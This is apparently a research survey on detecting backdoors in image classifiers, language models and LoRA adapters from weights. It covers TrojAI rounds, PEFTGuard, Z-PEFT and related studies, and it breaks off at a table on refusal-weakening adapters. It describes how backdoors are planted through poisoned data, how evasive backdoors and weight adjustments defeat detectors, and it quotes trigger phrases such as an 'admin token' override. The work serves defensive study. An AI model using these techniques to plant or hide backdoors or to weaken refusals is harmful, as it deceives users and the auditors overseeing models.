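Huster and colleagues found that the average Frobenius norms of clean and backdoored image classifiers from round 11 overlapped so heavily that a threshold did no better than chance. Backdoored networks might have been expected to have larger weights, since they have to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that saw the norm of every layer separately reached 64% accuracy, so the norms did contain some information. Lelle's success with magnitude on LoRA adapters is consistent with this result, because Lelle measured only the size of the change, whereas the norm of a complete network mostly reflects weights that have nothing to do with the backdoor.

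Huster and colleagues then asked whether a linear classifier could separate clean from backdoored networks using every individual weight as a feature. They handled each network architecture separately, because weights correspond only between networks with the same layers.

1. **Subtract a reference.** If the networks all started from the same pretrained model, the procedure subtracts that model's weights from each of them.
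2. **Normalize.** It divides each tensor (an array of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by the standard deviation of its entries.
3. **Sort, if necessary.** For networks without a common starting point, it flattens each tensor into a list and puts the entries in order of size.
4. **Choose tensors.** It trains a small classifier on each tensor alone, tests it on training networks held out for the purpose, and keeps the 25 tensors that do best.
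5. **Choose weights.** Within those tensors, it treats each weight as a detector in its own right, computes the AUC, and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUC is farthest from 0.5.
6. **Fit a logistic regression.** The predicted probability of a backdoor is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x holds the 1,000 selected values and the fitting process chooses the coefficients w and the constant b. A penalty on large coefficients limits overfitting.

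Subtracting the reference weights matters only because of the normalization that follows. On its own, the subtraction shifts every network by the same amount, and a linear classifier can shift its boundary to match. Suppose a typical base weight is 0.02 and fine-tuning changes it by 0.0002. The standard deviation of the tuned weights is then almost the same for every network, so dividing by it achieves little. Dividing the differences by their own standard deviation removes the overall size of the change and leaves its pattern. With the reference step, the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15.

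Choosing tensors before weights prevents the largest tensors from supplying nearly all the selected weights. A language model's token embedding matrix, which stores one vector for each word fragment in the vocabulary, may have 20 million entries, while a normalization layer has 64. Those 64 may be more informative, but a method that chose 1,000 weights from all the tensors at once would be unlikely to include them.

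In the fifth step, an AUC of 0.1 is as good as 0.9, because the regression can give that weight a negative coefficient. With few training networks, though, some weights can separate clean from backdoored networks by chance. If there are 12 networks of each kind, with 100 million weights each and no real signal in any of them, each weight has a 2 in 2.7 million chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about 74 weights would be expected to do so. With 25 networks of each kind, the expected number is about 0.000002. This fits Huster and colleagues' experience that the method generally needs about 50 training networks. In round 9, which had nine combinations of task and design, each classifier had only about 23 networks available, and many performed poorly. When the team added the networks from the published test set to the training data, every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6,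 and the average was 0.77.

On question answering, the hardest task in Round 9, the classifier did better on two smaller language models than on the larger RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues suggest that a model with spare capacity can absorb a backdoor with less disturbance, and that using models no bigger than their task requires would make tampering easier to detect. A provider makes a similar decision when it chooses a LoRA rank, but nobody in the competitions tested whether a low rank has the same effect.

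The method's clear failure was in round 13, where its AUC was 0.52. The test networks in that round had different triggers and a different distribution from the training networks. The only entry in the round with an AUC above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion.

### Why a shared base makes the problem easier

Sorting makes the features independent of neuron order because any arrangement of the same numbers gives the same sorted list. Both (0.3, −0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, −0.1) become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.7). Sorting also discards each weight's position. Huster and colleagues compared the standard settings with and without sorting on two collections of image classifiers, one trained from random starting weights and the other from pretrained models.

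| Starting point | Network and task | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | ResNet, 10 kinds of object | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random | ResNet, 100 kinds of object | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Pretrained | MobileNet, round 11 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pretrained | ResNet, round 11 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
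| Pretrained | Vision transformer, round 11 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Networks that start from the same pretrained model apparently keep their neurons in corresponding places, so the position of a change is informative, and sorting destroys that information. Reese and colleagues report that NIST, the organizer, trained networks from scratch where it could, partly because fine-tuning from a single source made detection significantly easier. A detector could examine the difference between a network and its source for odd behavior.

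LoRA adapters on one base model are an especially clean version of the easier case. The auditor has the exact weight difference and does not have to guess which reference model the developer used. The base is frozen, so row 500 of a given ΔW refers to the same neuron in every user's adapter. Different pairs of B and A can produce the same ΔW, but the auditor can avoid this ambiguity by working with their product. A screen for adapters should therefore keep the entries of ΔW in their original positions rather than sort them. A provider with many users could also subtract whatever their adapters have in common.

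Subtraction also hides backdoors that were already in the base model, because they cancel out of every ΔW. The provider has to find those by examining the base model itself.

### Language models

The competition results are much less encouraging for language models of the kind that personal adapters modify. TrojAI held two detection rounds on such models. Both used fine-tuned models because training from scratch was too expensive, so they should have belonged to the easier case. In the April 2024 round, four teams ranked the test models perfectly, but there were only 12 models. One successful method looked for text sequences that a model had memorized unusually well, which is not a weight-only test. The October 2024 round had 136 test models, and the detectors that NIST reviewed scored below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than always outputting 0.5.

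The October round had only 11 labeled models for training, far below the 50 or so that the linear classifier needs, so it is weak evidence of what a weight-only screen could do with several hundred labeled adapters. It does show that a shared starting point does not make up for a lack of examples. Reese and colleagues describe trojan detection in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can depend on abstract concepts or on the context of a conversation.

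In a separate competition at the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), participants knew the models had backdoors and had to find the triggers. The organizers supplied five versions of Llama-2-7B, each with a different secret phrase that made it comply with harmful requests. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries. The winning team compared embedding matrices between the models. Trigger tokens appear very often in the poisoned training data, so their vectors should differ more between models than those of other tokens. The team used this comparison to shortlist candidate tokens, then searched for each phrase by running the models and scoring their answers.

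Comparing embedding matrices narrowed the search, and it depended on having sister models that differed mainly in their triggers. A provider has plenty of sister models, but a typical LoRA adapter leaves the embedding matrix unchanged, so there are no differences to compare. The method would apply only to adapters that also train the embeddings, which an auditor can recognize from the extra arrays in the file.

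### Backdoors that evade known detectors

TrojAI's networks mostly tested detectors against ordinary backdoors. A competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference tested them against attackers who try to avoid detection. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,210 submissions from 70 teams. In the main detection track, participants had to distinguish clean small image networks from ones with backdoors that the organizers had made harder to find. The best of three established detectors reached an AUC of 0.737, and the winning entry reached 0.9998.

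In another track, participants tried to evade detection. They submitted 200 backdoored networks for recognizing handwritten digits, and the server ran three baseline detectors to distinguish them from clean ones. The backdoors had to work at least 97% of the time. The score was the highest AUC that any of the detectors achieved, so a lower score was better for the attacker.

| Backdoored networks | Highest AUC of the three baseline detectors |
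|---|---|
| Standard backdoors | 0.941 |
| Organizers' evasive backdoors | 0.739 |
| Third-place entry | 0.542 |
| Second-place entry | 0.526 |
| Winning entry | 0.493 |

The drop from 0.941 to 0.493 somewhat overstates the winners' success. Two of the baselines were fixed tests, and participants had an incentive to push those tests' AUC below 0.5, where a defender who noticed could reverse the ranking and do better than chance. But the remaining baseline, MNTD, was trained on the submitted networks and still fell to chance level. Mazeika and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which an attack had completely defeated it under those conditions.

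In the final round, the organizers used the second-place team's method to produce new networks, half of them clean, and invited participants to detect the backdoors. The established detectors scored between 0.490 and 0.603. Two teams scored 1.000 and a third scored 0.997.

Some of the best detectors worked directly on the weights. The winner of the main track computed summary statistics for each layer and fitted simple regressions to them, much as ICSI had done. One of the teams with a perfect score in the final round ran a time-series classifier on the raw parameters. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights.

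That conclusion comes from small image networks, and the defenders had the advantage of building their detectors after the attack was known, for a task in which participants learn from labeled examples. An auditor who meets a new attack has no such examples, so their situation is closer to that of the established detectors, which failed. The attackers had also optimized against three baselines, not against the detectors that later beat them. The results therefore support retraining a screen whenever a new attack becomes known, but give little reason to trust an old screen against an attacker who has studied it.

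### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

Competition results can't rule out backdoors that no practical detector could find. Mazeika and colleagues cite a theoretical paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), as evidence that such backdoors may exist. In the paper's scenario, a customer has an outside company train a classifier. The company is dishonest and wants to return a network that behaves normally but lets anyone with a secret key change its answer by slightly altering the input.

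Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability as cryptographers do. For every test D that runs in a feasible amount of time (polynomial in the size of the problem), the difference

|Pr[D(clean network) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored network) = 1]|

must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the secret key gets longer. In the language of screening, every feasible detector would have an AUC practically equal to 0.5.

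"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two kinds of result. The first applies to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist, and hides the backdoor only from observers who can query the network but not see inside it. Even with query access to both the original and the backdoored version, such an observer could not find a single input on which they differ. This seriously limits behavioral testing, but the result does not cover an auditor who reads the weights.

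The other result does cover that auditor, even one who also has the training data, but for much simpler models. The main case uses random Fourier features, where the network passes its input through a fixed layer of random numbers and trains only what comes after. The proof assumes that a certain problem about high-dimensional lattices cannot be solved efficiently. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights, under a different hardness assumption.

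These proofs assume that the trainer is dishonest. In the second result, the trainer plants the backdoor entirely through the choice of random numbers, so the training data can be clean. When a provider trains personal adapters on user data, the provider is instead the honest party. It picks the random starting values in A, sets B to zero and runs the training, while a hostile user or correspondent can influence only the data. The proof does not give such an attacker a way to plant an undetectable backdoor. A LoRA adapter also differs from the kind of network in the second result because it changes many layers of a transformer through training.

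None of this proves that the provider is safe. No theorem guarantees that poisoned data will leave a detectable trace in the weights, and the proofs would become more relevant if an attacker gained control of the training software. They also apply more closely to a hosting site that accepts finished adapters from strangers, because the uploader trained them. Such a site can't assume that a sufficiently good weight-only screen will catch every backdoor.

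### Training and test networks from the same source

In nearly every round, the organizers chose the designs, datasets, triggers and training settings, generated all the networks through the same process, and then split them into labeled and hidden sets. A high score therefore shows that a detector can recognize more networks from that process, but not that it has found something common to backdoors in general.

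TrojAI provides some evidence of how detectors perform on networks unlike those they were built for. The linear classifier's performance collapsed in round 13. NIST also took detectors from three successive image rounds and tested each on the networks from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the round they were built for but poorly on the others. Another team's detectors generalized more widely with each round, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of network by then. Not all of these detectors relied only on weights, so the comparison tells us more about the competition format than about any single method.

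A classifier can still detect trojans when only the trigger changes. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks to recognize clothing, using two visually different triggers, then fitted the classifier to networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, depending on the design and the direction of the test. Without sorting, it was between 0.45 and 0.63. But the same team had trained all 400 networks, so only the trigger was new.

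Detectors with good overall scores can also miss most backdoors of a particular type. In a TrojAI language round from January 2022, Reese and colleagues selected 25 detectors with good overall results. These detectors were right 32% of the time on networks with one kind of phrase trigger, compared with 86% on the rest. Detection accuracy in various rounds also depended on ordinary training settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. Lelle's weight-only screen for LoRA adapters had the same weakness, as its threshold failed when the rank changed.

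The organizers also decided which backdoors were strong enough to include. In the April 2024 language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. NIST had also trained 12 models with weaker backdoors but left them out of the round. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute later tested the four detectors with perfect scores on these models, and their scores varied widely. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection, with a median loss in AUC of less than 0.05. An attacker who can try a trigger many times, or against many users, may accept one that works only occasionally.

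The harmless networks were unrealistic too, because those within a round had all learned similar tasks from similar data, whereas each personal adapter learns from a different user's history. An adapter trained on legal correspondence and one trained on a teenager's messages may differ more from each other than either does from a backdoored copy of itself. No competition measured how many false alarms this variety would cause.

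A provider has one advantage over a competition entrant because it controls how the adapters are trained. It can train hundreds of clean and poisoned adapters with the same base model, rank and settings that its customers get. It still has to guess which triggers an attacker would choose, and its clean adapters need training histories as varied as those of its users.

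## Screening LoRA adapters for backdoors

Several groups have trained enough clean and backdoored LoRA adapters to measure how well backdoors can be detected from the weights alone. Detectors nearly always succeed on adapters from the same collection as their calibration set, but their results are far less consistent when the attack, adapter type, base model or even random seed changes.

### Near-perfect scores on familiar adapters

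*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the largest collection, a benchmark called PADBench with 13,300 adapters. Most modify Llama-2-7B, and the rest modify six other language models and two models that process images. A typical group has 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters for one combination of dataset, attack and settings. The backdoored adapters were trained on data in which 5% of the examples contained a trigger.

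Sun and colleagues used more varied triggers than most studies do. For adapters that classify news articles or film reviews, they used a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie, a particular sentence structure, and a rewriting of the text in biblical style. Any of these makes the adapter give the attacker's chosen label. Other adapters, which follow general instructions, produce toxic text when the input contains an odd word or a sentence that mentions Manchester United.

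PEFTGuard examines an adapter's raw weights. For Llama-2-7B, it computes the product BA for the query and value matrices in all 32 layers and stacks the 64 results into a 64 × 4096 × 4096 block of more than a billion numbers. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the matrices, shrinks the block, and a few ordinary network layers then compute a score. Sun and colleagues trained the detector on 80% of each group and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for every dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, and in the same range for all seven language models, with a separate detector for each. With only 100 training adapters, accuracy was still 97%. On instruction-following adapters, PEFTGuard was 100% accurate, while MNTD, a detector from the NeurIPS competition that has to run the model, was 51% accurate.

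Detectors can also work with much smaller inputs. In the first version of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) added up the changes to the four attention matrices in layer 21 of Llama-3.2-3B and computed five statistics from the sum. A logistic regression on these was 97% accurate, wrongly flagging one of 50 clean adapters and missing two of 50 backdoored ones. In the current version, they compute the five statistics for each matrix separately, which gives 20 features, and add Qwen and Gemma models. For each of the three base models, they fitted a detector to 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each. The detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

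The backdoor in this experiment was very simple: the model outputs the word "HACKED" after the token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". That word can sometimes be read from the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest output direction of one matrix and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens it promotes most. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the first token resembling "HACK" appeared on average at position 4.75. At 1%, the average was 20.35 (21 means no such token was on the list). A backdoor whose effect depends on the conversation would have no single word to promote.

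The clean test adapters were also easy to classify, since they were trained on the same datasets as the clean calibration adapters and differed only in their random seeds. PADBench has the same limitation, because Sun and colleagues drew the training data for each group at random from one dataset. Neither test measures how often a detector flags clean adapters trained on unfamiliar data, even though every new user's adapter is trained on such data.

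### Unfamiliar attacks

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on each of the four news-classification attacks in turn and tested it on the other three. The AUC averaged 0.82 over the twelve combinations, so the detector usually ranked backdoored adapters above clean ones even when it hadn't been trained on the attack. But in six combinations, accuracy was exactly 50%. The test sets were half clean and half backdoored, and the detector's threshold flagged either every adapter or none.

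When Sun and colleagues trained a detector on three attacks and tested it on the fourth, adding two techniques improved its accuracy. Contrastive learning trains the network to place adapters of the same class close together in its internal representation. Model fusion averages the weights of three detectors trained on the same data. When the attack left out of training used sentence structure as its trigger, accuracy was 68% with contrastive learning alone, 74% with fusion alone, and 91% with both. For the other three triggers, accuracy with both was between 90% and 95%.

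Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) designed *Z-PEFT* specifically to detect unfamiliar attacks. They argue that a classifier with access to raw weights can learn the peculiarities of one trigger, whereas spectral features discard most of that detail. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and each head has its own block of rows in the query and value matrices. For each head, Z-PEFT takes the blocks from the query change, the value change and the sum of the two, and computes 16 spectral features of each block, including its eight largest singular values. For Llama-2-7B, that makes 32 layers × 32 heads × 3 blocks × 16 features = 49,152 numbers, about one for every 22,000 in PEFTGuard's input. The classifier is again a logistic regression.

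The table gives each detector's AUC on one of the four news attacks after it was trained on the other three. The last column is for the five-feature detector that Pitzalis and colleagues rebuilt, for comparison, from the first version of the paper by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues.

| Unfamiliar trigger | PEFTGuard with both techniques | PEFTGuard after 24 hours of training | Z-PEFT | Five features, one layer |
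|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.922 | 0.802 | 0.949 | 0.366 |
| Rare word | 0.946 | 0.822 | 0.926 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.993 | 0.850 | 0.910 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |

Pitzalis and colleagues report that Z-PEFT clearly beats PEFTGuard, but they compared it with the version in the third column, whose training time allowed almost three passes through the data. Sun and colleagues' best version of PEFTGuard averages 0.96 on these tests, and Z-PEFT averages 0.94. Z-PEFT's main advantage is that it needs less compute and storage. Feature extraction and training took 31 minutes on a machine without a GPU, and the features of 850 adapters filled 164 megabytes, compared with 3.3 terabytes for PEFTGuard's input.

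The five-feature detector scored 97% on one collection of adapters but ranked those in PADBench no better than chance. Unfamiliar attacks were not the main reason, because when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, its AUC was still only 0.45 for the rare word, 0.41 for sentence structure and 0.64 for biblical style. The PADBench adapters differ from the ones it was designed for, since they have a rank of 256 instead of 16 and change only two of the four attention matrices. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test the newer version with 20 features, so these results apply only to the first version.

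Even in these tests, only the backdoored adapters were new to the detector, because all four news attacks share one pool of 250 clean adapters. Pitzalis and colleagues also trained Z-PEFT on a broad mix of datasets, adapter types and ranks, leaving out one group at a time. The news attacks were still fairly easy to detect, with AUCs between 0.88 and 1.00. But when they left out the instruction-following adapters whose trigger is the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", the AUC was 0.635, compared with 1.000 when the training set included other adapters from that group. A personal assistant's adapter is more like these instruction-following adapters than like a news classifier.

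### Other ranks and adapter types

A PEFTGuard detector trained only on rank-256 adapters was at least 96% accurate at every rank from 8 to 2048. When Pitzalis and colleagues left one rank out of Z-PEFT's training data, the AUC on that rank was above 0.98 for ranks up to 1024 and 0.96 at 2048. Lelle's rank-16 threshold, however, failed at ranks 8 and 32. It applied to a single measure of size, and sizes grow with rank, whereas detectors with thousands of inputs can also use the pattern of a change. Within each rank, Lelle's statistic still separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly, so an auditor who reads the rank from the file could set a separate threshold for each rank.

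Rank also affects the attack. In Lelle's experiments with 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. Poisoning enlarged the changes to the gate matrices by 4.6% at rank 8 and by 2.6% at rank 32, which gives some support to Huster and colleagues' earlier suggestion that tampering is easier to detect in models with little spare capacity. A low rank is therefore an easy precaution, though an attacker may be able to compensate with more poisoned examples.

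Neither detector worked on AdaLoRA adapters when its training data included none. AdaLoRA trains the singular values of the update directly and changes the rank of each matrix during training. After training on ordinary LoRA adapters, PEFTGuard was at least 99% accurate on the variants QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA, but its AUC on AdaLoRA was 0.000, meaning it ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Z-PEFT's AUC on AdaLoRA was 0.263 after training on all the other types. Both methods were perfect on AdaLoRA when their training data included AdaLoRA adapters. A hosting site would therefore need calibration adapters for every type it accepts, while a provider can avoid this by using one type for all its users.

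### Base models and random seeds

Lelle's experiments are the most informative test of transfer because they repeat one attack on several base models with several random seeds. For most of this work, Lelle measured the size of the change in each of an adapter's 196 matrices as a Frobenius norm divided by √(dk), then took the standard deviation of the 196 results.

This statistic measures how much an adapter's changes vary in size from matrix to matrix. If four matrices had changes of size 2, 2, 3 and 3, the standard deviation would be 0.5, and if the two larger changes grew to 3.2, it would rise to 0.6. Poisoning had a similar effect on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The gate and up matrices already had the largest changes, and these grew by 2.6% to 2.9%, while changes to the attention matrices grew by only 0.4% to 1.4%. The differences are small, but the statistic was higher for all 30 poisoned adapters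 than for any of the four clean ones.

Lelle then repeated the experiment on the 7B model of the same family. The scores in the table are in millionths.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and poisoned adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
| Scores of clean adapters | 102.4 to 105.2 | 57.8 to 63.2 |
| Scores of poisoned adapters | 106.2 to 111.9 | 57.3 to 64.2 |
| Average increase from poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
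| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| AUC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

The signal-to-noise ratio is the average increase divided by the standard deviation among clean adapters (Lelle calculated it from unrounded figures). Poisoning raises an adapter's score by about four standard deviations at 1.5B, but only about a quarter of a standard deviation at 7B, where the average increase is almost nine times smaller and the standard deviation is twice as large. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, a ratio of 4.2 would give an AUC of 0.999 and a ratio of 0.26 would give 0.57. The measured AUC at 7B was 0.645, which means the poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of the 76 possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 at 7B.

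Most of the noise came from the seed. The 7B adapters with seed 1 scored between 57.3 and 60.0 regardless of how much poison their training data contained, and those with seed 42 scored between 62.3 and 64.2. So the clean adapter with seed 42 looked more suspicious than any poisoned adapter with seed 1. Lelle attributes this to the random initial weights, but the seed also determined the order of the training examples and which ones to poison, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A provider could give all its adapters the same initial weights, which might remove part of the noise. Lelle suggests comparing each adapter with clean ones from several seeds. No published work has tested either remedy.

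The larger model was harder to screen even though the attack worked better on it. Fifteen poisoned examples gave a success rate of 96% at 7B and 31% at 1.5B. Yet the three 7B adapters trained with fifteen poisoned examples had an average score of 61.3, the same as the clean adapters.

However, PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT both did very well on Llama-2-7B, so it is possible to screen large models. Both methods combined many features and learned from hundreds of adapters, while Lelle tested one statistic at a time. The adapters in these studies also differed in rank, task and the matrices they changed, so it is unclear which difference explains the better results.

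On a third base model, Llama 3.2 1B, the statistic failed again, with an AUC of 0.56, but the plain average of the sizes over that model's 112 matrices separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly. This is weak evidence because there were only three adapters of each kind. A useless statistic would rank all the poisoned ones higher one time in 20, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from. At 1.5B, with four clean and 30 poisoned adapters, the corresponding probability is one in 46,376, so chance is a poor explanation for that result. However, four clean adapters are too few to estimate the false-positive rate well.

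The Llama adapters had also learned a different trigger from the same poisoned examples. The Qwen 1.5B adapters reacted to mentions of an RFC, while the two Llama adapters where the attack worked well reacted to almost anything that began with lowercase "per", including the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity". Lelle suggests that a narrow trigger enlarges the changes in a few matrices while a broad one enlarges them everywhere, which would explain why a different statistic worked. This is only a hypothesis because there were so few adapters.

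Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found a similar dependence on the base model. They described 2,104 adapters by their average spectral features and compared these profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 for profiles that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The average similarity was 0.32 for adapters with the same base model and −0.15 for adapters with different base models. Poisoning shifted the profiles within each model family, but poisoned adapters from different families did not cluster together.

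No one has yet shown that a weight-based backdoor detector works on a base model missing from its calibration set. Sun and colleagues note that PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the matrix dimensions change. Pitzalis and colleagues report AUCs of at least 0.99 on five base models, but they trained a separate detector for each. Lelle's threshold of 105.2 for the 1.5B model would have flagged nothing at 7B, where the highest score was 64.2. A provider that upgrades its base model has to build a new calibration set.

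### Poisoned training data without a working backdoor

Lelle also trained adapters with too few poisoned examples to create a backdoor. On the 1.5B model, the trigger worked no more often on adapters trained with three, five or ten poisoned examples than on a clean adapter. But the three adapters scored 106.0, 110.1 and 111.3, all above the threshold of 105.2. The adapter with ten poisoned examples scored higher than the average for adapters with 20, whose backdoors usually worked.

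Similarly, the triggers in PADBench's AdaLoRA adapters worked only 11% of the time on average, yet PEFTGuard identified these adapters with 100% accuracy after training on others like them. Both results suggest that the detectors respond to traces of poisoned training data whether or not the backdoor works.

A provider may welcome a warning that someone has tried to poison a user's data, even if the attempt failed. But a screen this sensitive could also raise false alarms. Poisoned examples contradict the rest of the training set, and the larger weight changes may come from fitting contradictory data. A user who changes their mind, or who writes very differently at work and at home, might produce similar changes. Lelle reports no control adapters trained on contradictory examples without a trigger, so it remains unclear whether the larger changes are specific to poisoning.

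Lelle used causal patching to find out which matrices the backdoor depends on. He ran the poisoned adapter on inputs that contain the trigger, but replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those a clean adapter produces for the same inputs. If the backdoor stops working, the replaced matrices were necessary for it. Lelle replaced one type of matrix in four neighboring layers at a time, using 30 inputs on which the attack normally succeeded 73% of the time.

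| Matrix type | Growth under poisoning | Lowest attack success after patching | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (attention) | 0.4% | 47% | 20–23 |
| Gate (feed-forward) | 2.9% | 10% | 17–20 |
| Down (feed-forward) | 1.9% | 3% | 18–21 |

Most of the backdoor was in the feed-forward matrices of the later layers. The down matrices mattered most even though the gate matrices had grown more, so a statistic is not reliably largest where the backdoor operates. The experiment compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one.

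This finding affects which matrices to screen. PEFTGuard, Z-PEFT and the 20-feature detector use only attention matrices. The language adapters in PADBench changed only those matrices, so any backdoor had to be there. If an adapter changes all seven types, the backdoor may be mainly in the matrices these detectors don't use. In Lelle's adapters at 1.5B, the average size of the attention matrices still had an AUC of 0.90, but the average size of the feed-forward matrices reached 0.99.

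### Comparison with a behavioral test

Lelle compared the weight statistics with a behavioral test designed for the same adapters. The test puts 21 phrases in front of prompt injections and records how often each phrase makes the adapter answer "benign". The score is the highest of these rates minus their average. A clean adapter scores close to zero because none of the phrases affect its answers, while a backdoored adapter scores high if one phrase is close enough to its trigger.

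On the 1.5B adapters, a threshold of 0.025 caught all 30 poisoned ones and cleared all four clean ones, even when the phrases did not include the exact trigger. It also cleared an adapter trained on five poisoned examples that had no working backdoor. Unlike the weight threshold, it needed no adjustment for the 7B model and Llama, where it classified all eleven adapters correctly, though only two of them were clean. It probably transfers because it applies to a rate of behavior, which is comparable across models, whereas the normal size of a weight change depends on the model and the adapter's rank.

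The test depends on guessing roughly what the trigger looks like. When Lelle removed every probe phrase that mentioned an RFC and reset the threshold, the test missed five of the 30 poisoned 1.5B adapters, all of which the weight statistic caught. The test failed completely on a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". Without that phrase or close variants among the probes, three poisoned adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one scored 0.029. At the original threshold, the test would have flagged that clean adapter and cleared at least one poisoned one. Lelle reports no weight statistics for the second trigger, although this is where a screen that doesn't require guessing the trigger would be most valuable.

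Lelle recommends the behavioral test as the more portable of the two, which is reasonable for an adapter with one known task. It suits personal adapters less well because the auditor has to know which wrong answer an attacker would want, and there is no single such answer for a personal assistant. The test also needs 21 × 60 = 1,260 answers per adapter. A provider could run it only on adapters flagged by a weight-only screen, but would then miss any backdoor the screen missed.

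### Attackers who edit the weights

In most of these experiments, the attacker did not try to evade detection. Sun and colleagues, however, tested PEFTGuard against an attacker who trains a copy of the detector on the same data, then adjusts a finished adapter's weights until the copy classifies it as clean. Adding random noise to the weights never got a backdoored adapter past the detector. Deliberate adjustments succeeded more often as they got stronger, but they also damaged the backdoor.

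Sun and colleagues' results suggest that attackers can evade detection without the considerable sacrifice that the paper concludes is necessary. With one mild adjustment, 34% of the backdoored adapters passed as clean, their triggers still worked 94% of the time, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. With a stronger adjustment, 87% passed and the triggers worked 57% of the time, with almost no loss of accuracy. An attacker who uploads many adapters to a public site needs only one to pass.

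This attack requires control over the finished adapter file. Someone who can only insert poisoned messages into a user's history can't adjust individual weights. A provider can also keep its detector and calibration adapters secret. Such an attacker could still choose poisoned examples that leave only a faint trace in the weights, but none of the studies tested this.

### Conditions for near-perfect scores

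Weight-based detectors consistently score close to 100% only when, compared with the test adapters, their calibration adapters have the same base model, include the same kind of backdoor, and are of the same type or a close variant. Rank matters less for a detector that uses many features, but it is critical for one that applies a threshold to a single measure of size. PEFTGuard needed only 100 to 200 calibration adapters for a single kind of attack.

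Even a provider that trains every adapter itself has to guess what kind of backdoor an adapter might contain, and the drop from 1.000 to 0.635 on one group of instruction-following adapters shows how much a wrong guess can reduce detection performance. The best available precaution is to train the detector on backdoors with several very different triggers and effects, then test it on a kind it has not seen.

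The clean adapters also have to resemble those under inspection. In every collection, the clean adapters were trained on a handful of public datasets that also supplied the calibration set. At 7B, changing the random seed was enough to hide the effect of poisoning on Lelle's statistics, and differences between users' histories could easily matter more than the seed. Before relying on such a screen, a provider should test it on clean adapters from users whose data wasn't used for calibration, and use the results to set the threshold.

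## Screening for weakened refusals and changed training objectives

Weakened refusals are a matter of degree, whereas a backdoored adapter contains something, usually planted on purpose, that a clean one lacks. Most adapters change how readily the model refuses, often after training on harmless data, and there may be no single trigger, example or matrix responsible for the change. The auditor has to judge how much an adapter has weakened the model's safety from a weight difference that also contains the changes the user wanted.

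The damage that harmless fine-tuning does to refusals can depend heavily on the order of the tasks. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained LoRA adapters on three harmless tasks in a row (generating code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions), merging each adapter into the model before training the next. They tried all six orders. The share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Science questions raised it to only 10.4% when they came first, but the two orders that ended with them averaged 47.7%. A provider that keeps retraining a user's adapter faces the same problem, because data that does little damage to one adapter may do a lot to another that has already drifted.

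Some of the lost refusals had been mistakes. The original Llama model refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, and after the three tasks it refused 12.3%. A screen that flags any drop in refusals would treat this improvement as damage.

Searching for the training examples that weaken refusals doesn't solve the problem either. Guo and colleagues measured how strongly training on each harmless example would conflict with the model's safety training, then fine-tuned all the weights on the 100 examples that conflicted least. The model still complied with more than 52% of harmful requests.

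### Telling one training objective from another

Paul's experiment is the most direct attempt to read a training objective from adapter weights. It used 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Adapters | Number | How Paul made them |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised training on preferred answers, various seeds |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | Preference training with swapped labels, 50 to 2,000 steps |
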